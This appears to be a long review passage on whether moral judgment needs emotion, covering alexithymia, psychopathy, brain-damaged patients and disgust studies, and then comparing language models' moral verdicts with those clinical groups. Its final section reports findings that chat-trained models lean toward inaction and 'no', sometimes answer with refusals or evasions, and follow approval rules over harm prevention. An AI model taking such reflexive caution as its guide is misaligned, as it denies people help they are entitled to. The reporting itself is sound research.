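Depression may account for some of the link between alexithymia and utilitarian answers. *Effect of subclinical depression on moral judgment dilemmas* analysed depressive symptoms and alexithymia together and found that only depressive symptoms predicted utilitarian answers. Many people with alexithymia are also depressed, and the Chinese researchers did not adjust for depression.

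### Psychopathic traits

*How psychopathy connects alexithymia to decisions that sacrifice others* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Turkish study in which Serra Şandor gave 20 dilemmas to 238 students. Students with more alexithymia accepted more sacrifices in personal dilemmas but not in impersonal ones. They also had more traits of primary psychopathy (callousness and weak emotional responses), and these traits statistically explained the whole link between alexithymia and the verdicts.

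This might mean that alexithymia makes people callous, which makes them more willing to sacrifice someone. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* instead puts psychopathy first. It reports that people with secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and emotionally unstable kind, have more alexithymia, which in turn makes them less concerned about avoiding harm. Şandor measured all the traits at the same time, so her analysis cannot show which comes first. The psychopathy and alexithymia questionnaires may also partly measure the same lack of feeling.

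### Multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord, provides a test outside autism. *Alexithymia in multiple sclerosis* reports that between 10 and 53 percent of patients have alexithymia, depending on the study. If alexithymia makes people more utilitarian, these patients should accept more sacrifices than healthy people do.

The first studies found the opposite. According to *Cognitive impairment in multiple sclerosis*, patients in these studies considered harmful acts less acceptable and reacted more emotionally to the dilemmas. In 2015 Gleichgerrcht and colleagues compared 38 multiple sclerosis patients with 38 healthy people, and the patients reported less concern for others but more personal distress. That distress may have influenced their judgments more than their lower concern did, as Patil and colleagues proposed for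 autism.

A later study fits this explanation less well. Compared with healthy people, the patients again considered harm less acceptable but reacted less emotionally, so their refusals may have had little to do with emotion. *Distinguishing the role of positivity bias, cognitive impairment and emotional reactivity*, a plan for a new experiment, notes that 40 to 70 percent of patients have cognitive problems, which could make it harder to weigh the consequences of a sacrifice. In August 2026 the editorial *Neuroimaging in affective neuroscience* still reported that only some studies had linked alexithymia in multiple sclerosis to altered moral judgment.

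### Lacking, not noticing and not using an emotion

Much of the confusion comes from treating three different conditions as one: lacking an emotion, not recognising it, and not using it to judge. Maria, Peter and Ruth, for example, might all read about the man on the footbridge. Maria's body does not react, and she feels nothing. Peter's heart races and his stomach tightens, but he does not recognise this as horror and says that he feels nothing in particular. Ruth feels horror and says so, but she decides by asking which rule applies.

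Most items on the Toronto scale concern difficulties like Peter's, but researchers who explain utilitarian answers by blunted emotion assume that high scorers are like Maria. Peter might still refuse to push the man because of a reaction he cannot name. The causal claim requires only that emotion affects the verdict, whether or not the person knows it does.

The evidence from bodily reactions is mixed on which description fits people with alexithymia. Şandor showed emotional pictures to 49 of her students, selected for high or low alexithymia. The high scorers had weaker skin responses and said they felt less, which suggests they were more like Maria. In Cecchetto, Korb and colleagues' *Emotional reactions in moral decision-making are influenced by empathy and alexithymia* (2017), people with more alexithymia also had weaker skin responses while they judged dilemmas, but they reported ordinary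 feelings and made ordinary choices. They may have reported what they thought they ought to feel.

On Brewer and colleagues' interpretation, autistic adults resemble Ruth. The experiment in *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* counts against this as a general description. In it, 30 autistic and 27 non-autistic adults read plain or graphic descriptions of accidental and deliberate harms and decided how much punishment the person responsible deserved. Graphic language led the autistic adults to recommend more punishment for accidents, though not for deliberate harm. So emotion seems to have affected their verdicts when the story was upsetting enough. Brewer's short statements may have aroused too little feeling to do so.

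Combining these methods could distinguish the three conditions. Researchers could describe the same harm in plain and graphic language, record each person's bodily reaction, and ask what they feel and what their verdict is. The graphic version should change little in someone like Maria. Peter should react physically to it and perhaps change his verdict, although he would report no particular emotion. Ruth should react physically and say she is horrified, but give the same verdict on both versions.

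## What the dissociations can show about emotion's role

Maria, the imaginary reader who felt nothing about the man on the footbridge, would be far more important evidence if she had never felt any emotion. If she still judged that pushing him was wrong, her case alone would show that moral judgment does not need emotion.

People who have lost both emotion and moral judgment are weaker evidence, however many there are, because something else may have caused both losses. In the two young adults who suffered prefrontal damage in infancy, for example, trouble learning from punishment could explain both their lack of guilt and their poor moral reasoning.

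Nobody has found a person with no emotion at all, and studying such a person might not settle whether moral judgment needs emotion. Sackris and Rosenberg Larsen discuss akinetic mutism, a condition that can follow severe brain injury, in which patients are awake but hardly speak or move. One patient explained after recovering that she had kept silent because she had "nothing to say" and nothing "mattered". She gave no verdicts of any kind, so her silence does not show that moral judgment in particular needs emotion. She may also have lost the drive to act rather than the ability to feel.

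The clinical groups have only partial losses:

| Group | Age of onset | What is reduced | Moral verdicts | Claim most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with vmPFC damage | Adulthood | Guilt, compassion, bodily reactions to upsetting pictures | Normal in easy cases, more sacrifices in hard ones | Constitutive and causal |
| People with early vmPFC damage | Infancy or childhood | Guilt, learning from punishment | More approval of harm for personal gain | Developmental |
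| Psychopaths | Probably childhood | Probably concern for others, though not all emotion | Close to normal | Constitutive and developmental |
| Autistic people | Early childhood | Mainly understanding of what others think and feel | Mostly normal, but harsher on accidents | None directly |
| People with alexithymia | Varies | Recognition of their own emotions, perhaps also strength of feeling | Slightly more sacrifices | Causal, weakly |

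### The constitutive claim and residual emotion

To refute the constitutive claim, researchers would need to find someone who makes a genuine moral judgment without even a disposition to feel the matching emotion. Adults with vmPFC damage come closest, because they held ordinary moral beliefs before their injuries and then lost much of their guilt and compassion. Psychopaths are also candidates. A defender of the claim can reply that these people still have enough emotion, or that their judgments are not genuine.

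Rosenberg Larsen proposes, on behalf of sentimentalists, that psychopaths have all the usual emotions but feel them less strongly. He compares psychopathy to poor eyesight. In his account, a moral judgment has a direction (right or wrong) and a strength (how right or how wrong), and weak feeling reduces only the strength.

Suppose an ordinary person's disapproval is 100 for murder, 60 for theft and 10 for jaywalking, while a psychopath feels everything a quarter as strongly. The psychopath's disapproval is 25, 15 and 2.5. Both people call all three acts wrong and rank them in the same order, so asking whether each act is wrong would not reveal the difference. Rosenberg Larsen therefore suggests asking which wrongs should be illegal. Most people would think it wrong to put blue ink in someone's shampoo, but would not want a law against it. If both people want to ban any act that scores above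 20, the ordinary person would ban murder and theft, and the psychopath only murder.

Rosenberg Larsen also thinks a sentimentalist should expect psychopaths to give ordinary answers to sacrificial dilemmas. That is less clear, because these dilemmas set horror at killing one person against concern for the several who could be saved. If psychopaths feel less horror but the same concern, they should sometimes approve of the killing when most people would not. Their answers would stay ordinary only if their concern were weaker by a similar amount.

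Some evidence already exists about how strongly psychopaths disapprove of harm. In the Wisconsin prison experiment, they judged failed attempts to harm about as severely as other prisoners did, although weaker disapproval should have made them more lenient. But a man whose feelings are all weak may still give the worst rating to the worst act he can think of and adjust his other ratings to match. Rosenberg Larsen accepts that such a uniform reduction would be hard to detect.

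His account also needs a minimum level of emotion for moral judgment. If any trace is enough, no patient could refute the constitutive claim. A fair test would select people by how weakly they feel emotion, not by their PCL-R scores, and check whether those who feel least also condemn wrongdoing least severely.

Prinz has a further defence, because he claims only that moral judgment requires a disposition to feel emotion. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone drops it. Similarly, a vmPFC patient may still have a disposition to feel horror at murder, even if his injury usually blocks the feeling. The patients' sweat responses to upsetting pictures became much more normal when they described the pictures aloud, which gives this idea some support.

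Such a defence is useful only if we can tell when someone has lost the disposition. Prinz's test is whether the person would feel disapproval if she watched a murder. If EVR's operation had removed all his capacity for disapproval, the test implies that he would have stopped believing murder was wrong while he was under the anaesthetic, even though he could still reason about moral problems at a high level afterwards. Prinz could accept this strange consequence, but he would need a reason that did not depend on his own theory.

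### Judgments in inverted commas

The other reply is that the patients and psychopaths do not make genuine moral judgments. The philosopher R. M. Hare (not Robert Hare, who developed the checklist) pointed out in 1952 that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. An atheist may say that eating meat on Good Friday is a sin, meaning only that some Christians consider it one. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that psychopaths do not really make moral judgments either, at least not in the way other people do.

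Critics object that this reply is often circular. If the only reason to discount someone's moral judgments is that he lacks emotion, no unemotional person could be a counterexample, however well he judged. A defender needs independent evidence that the person is only reporting other people's views.

Finlay's evidence is that psychopaths act without regard to the standards they repeat. Using this to defend the constitutive claim is not circular, because it does not appeal to their missing feelings, but it is inconclusive, since many people sincerely believe that adultery is wrong and commit it anyway. Finlay also assumed, for the sake of argument, that psychopaths make unusual mistakes in moral judgment, which later experiments mostly failed to confirm.

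The reply is less plausible for vmPFC patients, whose unusual answers to hard dilemmas cannot simply be reports of common opinion. The philosopher Michael Cholbi (2006) made the subtler suggestion that the patients can reason from moral premises without believing them. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers with an example. Someone may accept that if enslaving people is wrong, selling them is wrong too, but she can't conclude from this that selling people is wrong unless she also accepts that enslaving them is wrong. Since the patients do answer questions about whether acts are wrong, they must accept some moral claims outright.

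If Cholbi replied that patients with vmPFC damage only suppose their moral claims to be true, he would have to explain how an injury turned their moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content, when such damage does not seem to erase their other knowledge. Roskies wrote before the 2007 experiments and assumed that the patients' moral answers were normal. Their unusual answers to hard dilemmas weaken that assumption but don't suggest that the patients had stopped believing what they said.

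Adults with vmPFC damage therefore probably make genuine moral judgments. They do not refute the constitutive claim, mainly because they still have some emotion.

### Moral judgment and motivation

Philosophers have used the same patients to test motivational internalism. A person who sincerely judged an act wrong but had no motivation to avoid it would refute that view. Because emotions normally motivate people, such a person would also be a problem for most versions of the constitutive claim. But she would be an equal problem for a Kantian who thinks recognising a duty is enough to motivate someone.

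Roskies first presented vmPFC patients as counterexamples to internalism in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003). She argued that the patients disprove the internalist claim that moral judgments always motivate people, and that the claim that moral judgments usually do so is too weak to be philosophically interesting. Her evidence was that the patients answer moral questions correctly but behave poorly and have weak skin responses.

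Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that the evidence shows neither that the patients make the relevant judgments nor that they lack motivation. Deciding what Heinz should do in a story is different from deciding what one ought to do oneself in the middle of a quarrel. Internalists are mainly concerned with judgments about one's own conduct, and the patients may fail to make these when it matters. A weak sweat response to a picture also does not show that someone lacks motivation to act.

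Later evidence supports Kennett and Fine on motivation. In the 2024 experiment with the handle, vmPFC patients worked less than other people to help a stranger, but they still did some work. Internalism requires only some motivation, so reduced motivation does not refute it. However, nobody asked the patients whether they thought they *ought* to help the stranger.

The patients' conduct does not settle the matter either. Cholbi argues that someone who believes an act is right characteristically has some motivation to do it, so the patients' lack of motivation is evidence that they lack the belief. Roskies replies that this depends on what "characteristically" means. If it means "always", Cholbi has assumed the internalism he is trying to defend. If it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions. The patients also make bad decisions about their own money and careers, so their injuries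 may have weakened the connection between judgment and action in general.

Victor Kumar says that psychopaths make only "proto moral judgments". On this view, their capacity for moral judgment is partial, so they are not clear counterexamples to internalism. Kumar relied largely on their apparent trouble with the moral/conventional distinction. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018), in *Psychopathy*, describe how opinion shifted after later studies did not find that trouble. If psychopaths can draw the distinction, there is less reason to think that their judgments are only partly moral.

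### The causal claim

The strongest version of the causal claim is that every moral verdict depends on an emotion felt at the time. A single verdict reached without emotion would refute this. The vmPFC patients came close to providing one when they refused to abandon a baby for convenience, since they probably felt much less horror than other people would. A weaker version is that emotion affects some verdicts. To refute it, researchers would have to reduce people's emotions, change nothing else, and find that all their verdicts stayed the same. The patients' answers to hard dilemmas suggest that some verdicts would change.

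But brain damage always affects more than emotion. The patients may also have trouble imagining or valuing outcomes, so lost emotion may not explain their answers. Researchers can test emotion's role independently by changing what healthy people feel and seeing whether their moral judgments change. Psychologists have mostly used disgust, because a foul smell can cause it when nobody has done anything wrong. Anger is less suitable, since people usually get angry about something they already consider wrong.

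*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 experiments in which people judged moral offences while feeling disgust from an unrelated source, such as a fart spray or a film scene in a filthy toilet. On average, the disgusted participants judged the offences 0.11 standard deviations more harshly, a difference that accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variation in verdicts. The average effect was 0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones. After a statistical correction for missing studies, it was −0.01.

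An experiment with two groups would need about 1,300 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.11. Landy and Goodwin think even 0.11 may be too high, because some methods gave participants something to disapprove of. For instance, people who filled in a questionnaire at a greasy desk may have been annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it.

Disgusting tastes and smells had larger effects than pictures or memories. In one such study, which Prinz co-wrote in 2011, 57 people drank something bitter, something sweet or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged offences more harshly than the others, by over one standard deviation. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people across 11 studies. The combined differences were much smaller and not reliably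 different from zero. In one further analysis, people who had the bitter drink gave harsher verdicts than those who had water, but not than those who had the sweet drink, so the evidence for any effect of disgust was weak.

Prinz has also suggested that a negative feeling about an act can be enough to make someone believe it is wrong. Landy and Goodwin found a small effect of this kind (0.21 standard deviations) in 13 experiments on harmless acts, but warned that the evidence was preliminary. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two later experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, which provided substantial evidence that disgust had no effect on judgments of neutral or wrong acts.

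*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), a more recent meta-analysis of 101 studies, found an effect of 0.40, which seems to contradict the earlier results. But 49 of the studies were correlational, and it included only peer-reviewed work, which leaves out many of the null results. The link was also stronger for people's general tendency to feel disgust than for disgust that experimenters induced.

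That general tendency clearly has some connection with moral judgment. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of .23 in data from 72,443 people. However, disgust may not make people judge harshly. Landy and Goodwin point out that someone who is strict about hygiene may notice more body odour and dog mess, and so feel disgust more often.

### What follows from the disgust experiments

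May (2018), in *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust*, concludes from this research that disgust is usually an effect of moral judgment and hardly ever a cause. He notes that even the successful experiments mostly changed how severely people condemned an act, not whether they condemned it. In one of them, participants had learned under hypnosis to feel disgust when they read a particular word. They rated a case of bribery at 91 out of 100 for wrongness when its description included the word and 79 when it did not, so they judged it clearly wrong either way.

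May also cites evidence about whether disgust or moral judgment comes first. People who give up meat for moral reasons find it more disgusting than those who give it up for their health, which suggests that their moral views caused the disgust. In two experiments from one laboratory, recordings of brain activity suggested that people made a moral judgment before they processed the information that would disgust them. This order fits the proposal by Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser that emotion often follows moral judgment.

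These findings are a serious problem for Prinz's suggestion that a bad feeling alone can produce a moral belief. They matter less for interpreting vmPFC damage, because the disgust in the experiments had nothing to do with the offence, whereas the patients seem to lack horror at the killing itself. People may ignore a bad smell because it is irrelevant, but still let their horror at pushing a man off a bridge affect their verdict. Landy and Goodwin also accept that other feelings, such as anger at the offence, may have a large influence.

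May allows that emotion can help people notice morally important facts. For example, disgust at the details of a murder may make someone realise how badly it affected a child who saw it. He compares this to learning from a smartphone that shared needles spread disease. The phone helps its owner judge that sharing needles is wrong, but it is not part of her capacity for moral judgment. Even so, if people without the emotion often missed such facts, their verdicts would change, and that would be enough to support the weaker causal claim.

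### The developmental claim

The developmental claim would be false if someone who had lacked the relevant emotions since infancy grew up to make ordinary moral judgments. Studying patients who suffered brain damage as adults cannot test this, because they learned right from wrong while their emotions were normal. Roskies compares them to people with hippocampal damage, who have trouble forming new memories but still know who they are. She proposes that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them.

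Researchers could test her proposal in adults. If it is right, a patient injured in 1985 should still know that theft is wrong, but might have trouble forming moral views about newer acts, such as posting someone's private photographs online. He might judge that act by applying an old rule about privacy, so the test would need cases that no familiar rule clearly covers.

Nichols's theory is that feeling gives rules against harm their special force. If so, a person who has a rule against hitting but no feeling about other people's suffering should treat that rule more like one against talking in class. Roskies sees no sign that vmPFC patients have trouble telling these two kinds of rule apart. Nichols could make a similar defense, that the patients' rules acquired special force in childhood and kept it after the feeling weakened. That would make his theory consistent with the adult patients,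 but it would then be a theory of how people learned the rules rather than how they judge now.

Psychopaths are a better test if their lack of concern for others began in early childhood, because their nearly ordinary moral judgments would then count against the idea that children need a normal amount of concern to learn morality. But they probably had some concern, which may have been enough. Researchers have also mostly tested them as adults and can only infer what they felt as toddlers.

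Even a clear counterexample would not show how most children learn right from wrong. A child who felt nothing when others cried might learn from his parents' explanations that hitting is wrong. His case would show that moral development does not require concern for others, but most children could still learn through such concern.

Early vmPFC damage has worse effects than later damage. This is the best evidence for the developmental claim, but it doesn't show whether a lack of emotion or something else disrupts moral development. To find out, researchers would need to compare children who respond weakly to others' distress but learn normally from punishment with children who respond normally to distress but learn poorly from punishment. Studying most autistic people wouldn't settle the question, because they seem to feel ordinary concern once they recognise that someone is suffering.

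### Whether moral judgment can fail on its own

All these tests assume that moral judgment is something an injury or disorder could impair separately. Sackris doubts this and argues as follows:

1. If psychopaths had impaired moral judgment but normal reasoning in general, there would have to be a brain system or a set of emotions devoted to moral judgment.
2. The evidence suggests that there is no such system or set of emotions.
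3. So psychopaths should not have impaired moral judgment while their general reasoning is intact.

Sackris draws part of his evidence from Greene's dual-process theory. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode, and thinks people use both for all kinds of decisions, not just moral ones. Sackris adds that emotion seems to guide everyday choices too. If psychopaths felt very little in general, they should have trouble choosing food and clothes, and it would be surprising that they are often impulsive.

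EVR fits this picture, since he had trouble choosing restaurants as well as trouble in his marriage and business. But a general capacity can still fail in one area if it lacks a particular kind of information. A music critic who cannot hear high notes may judge cello recitals well and piccolo recitals badly, even though he uses the same faculty for both. Similarly, someone who responds weakly to other people's distress might judge harm unusually but make everyday choices normally. Blair's theory requires only this selective weakness, not a part of the brain devoted to morality.

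Sackris accepts that emotion may be necessary for moral judgment because it is necessary for all judgment. If so, judging that a lie is wrong would need emotion, but so would judging that a bridge is safe. Hume's followers want a closer connection between emotion and moral judgment than that, while Kant's followers can accept that a person must care about something to think at all. To test for a closer connection, researchers would have to give the same patients moral questions and equally difficult questions about money, safety or taste, and see whether a loss of feeling changes their moral answers more than the others.

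## How language models' moral verdicts compare with the clinical profiles

Researchers have given many of the psychologists' tests of moral judgment to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Its developer then trains it further to give answers that people find helpful and acceptable. Researchers can compare a model's moral verdicts with those of the clinical groups without first deciding whether the model feels anything.

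### Caution and a preference for "no"

In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reversed the question so that "no" supported the opposite course.

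Neither vmPFC patients nor psychopaths are known for the caution that language models show in their moral verdicts. This caution seems to come from the developers' training. Cheung and her colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no", but the version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

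Only some newer models prefer "no". For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, while varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a bias of 0.91 towards "no" (the maximum is 1). Of that 0.91, 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position as the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias towards either word, but it tended to agree both when asked if it approved and when asked if it opposed.

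These biases can hide fairly stable verdicts. When the models wrote their decisions in their own words, they committed to one course of action 97.5 percent of the time. These decisions agreed well with the models' numerical ratings (median correlation .87).

### Condemning an act and helping with it

Some studies of offenders and students suggested that psychopathic people judge normally but choose differently, and one experiment found something similar in GPT-5. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, researchers gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 stories about taboo acts that harm nobody, much like Haidt's story about the brother and sister. The models' verdicts resembled people's but were slightly more lenient. Their ratings of an act's wrongness depended on their ratings of how much it would bother them, rather than on their ratings of its harm. In people, this pattern suggests an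 emotional reaction, but a model could learn it from human writing, where people often call the same acts both wrong and disgusting.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 consistently condemned such acts but often helped with them when asked. This looks like normal judgment with deviant choice, but it is weak evidence of indifference to other people, because the acts harmed nobody and GPT-5 always refused in a comparison case where the request was openly malicious. Similarly, a vegetarian shop assistant may think eating meat is wrong and still sell steak.

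Models' choices can also be more lenient than their judgments. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models largely agreed with people about whether patients were responsible for their harmful behaviour, but were less willing to say that a patient deserved to lose access to care because of it.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) argues that whether models act on their own moral judgment depends on the training they receive after learning to predict text. One of its experiments used 264 scenarios in which following a written approval rule would let someone else suffer a loss. The models' restraint followed the rule rather than the aim of preventing harm. This differs from the profile of psychopaths, who also neglect victims but are not known for obeying workplace rules.

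### Easy and hard dilemmas

Patients with vmPFC damage refused harms that almost everyone rejects, but in hard personal dilemmas they accepted sacrificing someone more often than other people did. No published study appears to have given language models the 50 Iowa scenarios. The closest is *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), which gave Greene's 60 scenarios to two versions of GPT-3.5, 30 times each, and to 30 people.

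Both models accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones. The gap was 2.2 standard deviations in the older version and 12.1 in the newer one, compared with 0.7 in people. The models' gaps are so large partly because a model's answers vary little from one run to the next. Even so, the models accepted personal harms less often, whereas Moretto's vmPFC patients accepted both kinds about equally often.

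On easy cases, language models' moral verdicts resemble those of the patients and of other people. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), GPT-4.1 chose the moral action about 99 percent of the time in clear-cut scenarios and about 71 percent in ambiguous ones.

The best-known hard case gives less consistent results. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, March 2026) tested four models with different wordings, 100 times each. Two of them, o3-mini and o3, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" to sacrificing one person to save five.

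| Dilemma and model | "Should I?", dilemma only named | "Should I?", dilemma described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Switch: GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch: o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch: o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2% | 71% | 53% |
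| Footbridge: o3 | 5% | 43% | 9% |

Once Himmelreich described the switch case, GPT-4o followed the usual human pattern of accepting the switch but not the push. The reasoning models accepted the push more often when he described it, but this is weak support for Greene's view that reasoning favours utilitarian answers, because o3 rarely called the push permissible and GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, usually did. GPT-4o-mini also said "yes" to a version of the switch case in which "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings, so its 92 percent acceptance of the push may not reflect a verdict.

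*CORDA* (2026) tested language models on four scenarios that each sacrifice one person to save five but differ in how directly the harm comes about. The models' choices shifted with directness, despite instructions to put the overall benefit first. The researchers suggest that training to avoid harmful responses had overridden the instructions. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to the vmPFC patients.

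Models match the patients most closely when they discuss dilemmas together. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models alone and in groups of two or three copies. The odds of a higher rating for a personal sacrifice were about 1.8 times as great in groups as alone, while ratings of impersonal sacrifices did not reliably change. But healthy people also become more utilitarian in groups, so the shift is not a sign of impairment.

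On other dilemmas, the models' answers follow no consistent pattern. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that earlier studies had given to Iranian volunteers. One asked whether a hospital director should take his own son off a ventilator to save five other patients. Both models gave deontological answers to some scenarios and utilitarian answers to others.

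The reasons models give look more like those of patient EVR, who scored very well in Kohlberg's interview. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classified more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas. Most responses fell into the two highest of Kohlberg's six stages, while most people are at the fourth. Some models also chose actions that did not fit the reasons they gave. As with EVR, high scores do not show which verdict a model will reach.

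### Moral and conventional rules

The psychopaths Blair tested said that conventional rules would hold even if the teacher lifted them. No published study appears to have asked language models whether such rules depend on authority, so nobody knows whether they would answer the same way.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi, an earlier program designed to answer moral questions, on 16 acts that were odd but not immoral. Delphi labelled 11 of them "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, although people had given these acts an average wrongness rating of 0.2 out of 4. These mistakes resemble the severe judgments of Blair's psychopaths, but "wrong" can also mean improper, and nobody tested whether permission would change Delphi's answer.

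A later study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), had GPT-4 explain what was wrong with moral offences, such as punching someone, and conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. People rated the quality of the explanations, and they preferred GPT-4's to human ones more strongly for the moral offences. The study did not test whether GPT-4 distinguished the two kinds of offence.

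Newer models can tell moral standards from other kinds. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied 14 small and medium-sized models whose inner workings researchers can inspect. It used pairs of phrases that differed in one respect. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others concerned manners, prudence, taste or evidence. The internal components that affected the models' moral verdicts affected their other verdicts about equally, which recalls Sackris's claim that people have no separate system for moral judgment.

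Yet when Liga and colleagues asked what kind of matter each pair concerned, the models picked the same standard as human raters 81 to 92 percent of the time. Grammar is also a set of conventions, and in *Value Entanglement* (2026), bad grammar had no reliable effect on the moral ratings given by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that can distinguish morality from convention in these ways might still fail Blair's task, because recognising a rule as etiquette is different from saying that a host may waive it.

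### Intentions and motives

Patients with vmPFC damage tended to excuse failed attempts to harm, but language models can take intentions into account. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's ratings of intention and permissibility correlated with people's ratings on newly written dilemmas.

Models seem to differ from people mainly when a story leaves the motive open. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing for services the colleague never provided. Five models ranked the doctor's character much as people did across versions in which he kept quiet or reported the fraud. But when he reported it, the models rated him as more helpful and less hostile than people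 did.

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found the same bias in Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. On a six-point scale, the models rated the doctor's intent to harm his colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did, and his concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher.

In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people suggested that he wanted to hurt or embarrass his colleagues. Gemma 4, a Google model, gave this explanation at most 1 percent of the time. When the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge, the figure rose to between 55 and 93 percent. Gemma could therefore identify malice when the story supplied a motive, but rarely inferred it otherwise. This differs from the vmPFC patients' leniency, because the stories they judged made the character's harmful intention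 clear.

### Punishing unfairness and imitating psychopaths

*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models responded strongly to unfairness to strangers, whereas a weak response might be expected if they judged like people with blunted emotions. The study compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 model "agents", which were four models playing many different characters. Each participant saw one player divide 30 points with another and could give up some of their own points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero.

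The models punished more often than people did, and the price of punishing affected their decisions less. They punished a split of 16 to 14 about as readily as one of 20 to 10, while people punished more as the split became more unequal. Being asked to rate their feelings before deciding made both people and models more likely to punish. The link between unpleasant feelings and punishment was stronger in o3-mini (correlation −.73) than in people (−.19).

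The vmPFC patients also punished unfairness readily in the Ultimatum Game, but they were the ones receiving the unfair offers. The models' indifference to losing points is also hard to interpret, because points are worth nothing to a model. Once a model has written that it feels bad, it may punish only because punishing is consistent with what it wrote.

Models can also imitate people with particular personalities. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes a 2026 study by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues, who compared 404 people with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek on the dilemmas of the CNI model. People with more malicious or manipulative traits were less sensitive to moral norms. The models exaggerated this difference, and their "dark" characters had norm sensitivity close to zero. They also gave almost identical answers when playing a psychopath,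 a narcissist, a sadist or a manipulator. The results show how the models portray psychopaths, but do not suggest that models judge like psychopaths when they are not prompted to.

Changing a model internally had less effect on some verdicts. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) strengthened features inside a model that are linked to such traits. The model's answers to five dilemmas, including one about testing on animals to find a cure for AIDS, stayed at 1 or 2 on the rating scale after every change.

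### Why the comparison is limited

None of the clinical profiles fits these results well. The closest is normal judgment with deviant choice, because GPT-5 was willing to help with acts it condemned, but that experiment involved no victims. Overall, the models' verdicts resemble those of ordinary people more than those of any patient group, though the resemblance is loose. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ratings from GPT-4o and an older model correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations.

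Models may also have learned the answers to the classic tests. Their training data almost certainly include discussions of the footbridge case and most people's answers to it, and Huang accepts that the 20 dilemmas were probably in the training data too. EVR's answers to familiar questions raised a similar problem. To reduce this problem, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a new story about a car crash for *Road Rage Against the Machine*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver for the same accident, as people did. The models could not have memorised answers to that story, but they could have picked up a general distrust of driverless cars from what people write.

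Wording is a larger problem for models than for patients. People may answer somewhat differently when asked "Would you?" rather than "Is it acceptable?", but GPT-4o's acceptance of pulling the switch rose from 14 to 100 percent when Himmelreich described the dilemma instead of just naming it. With the original wording, most of the answers that weren't "yes" were refusals or evasions, which a researcher could easily mistake for moral objections. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had said "yes" to that wording 30 percent of the time.

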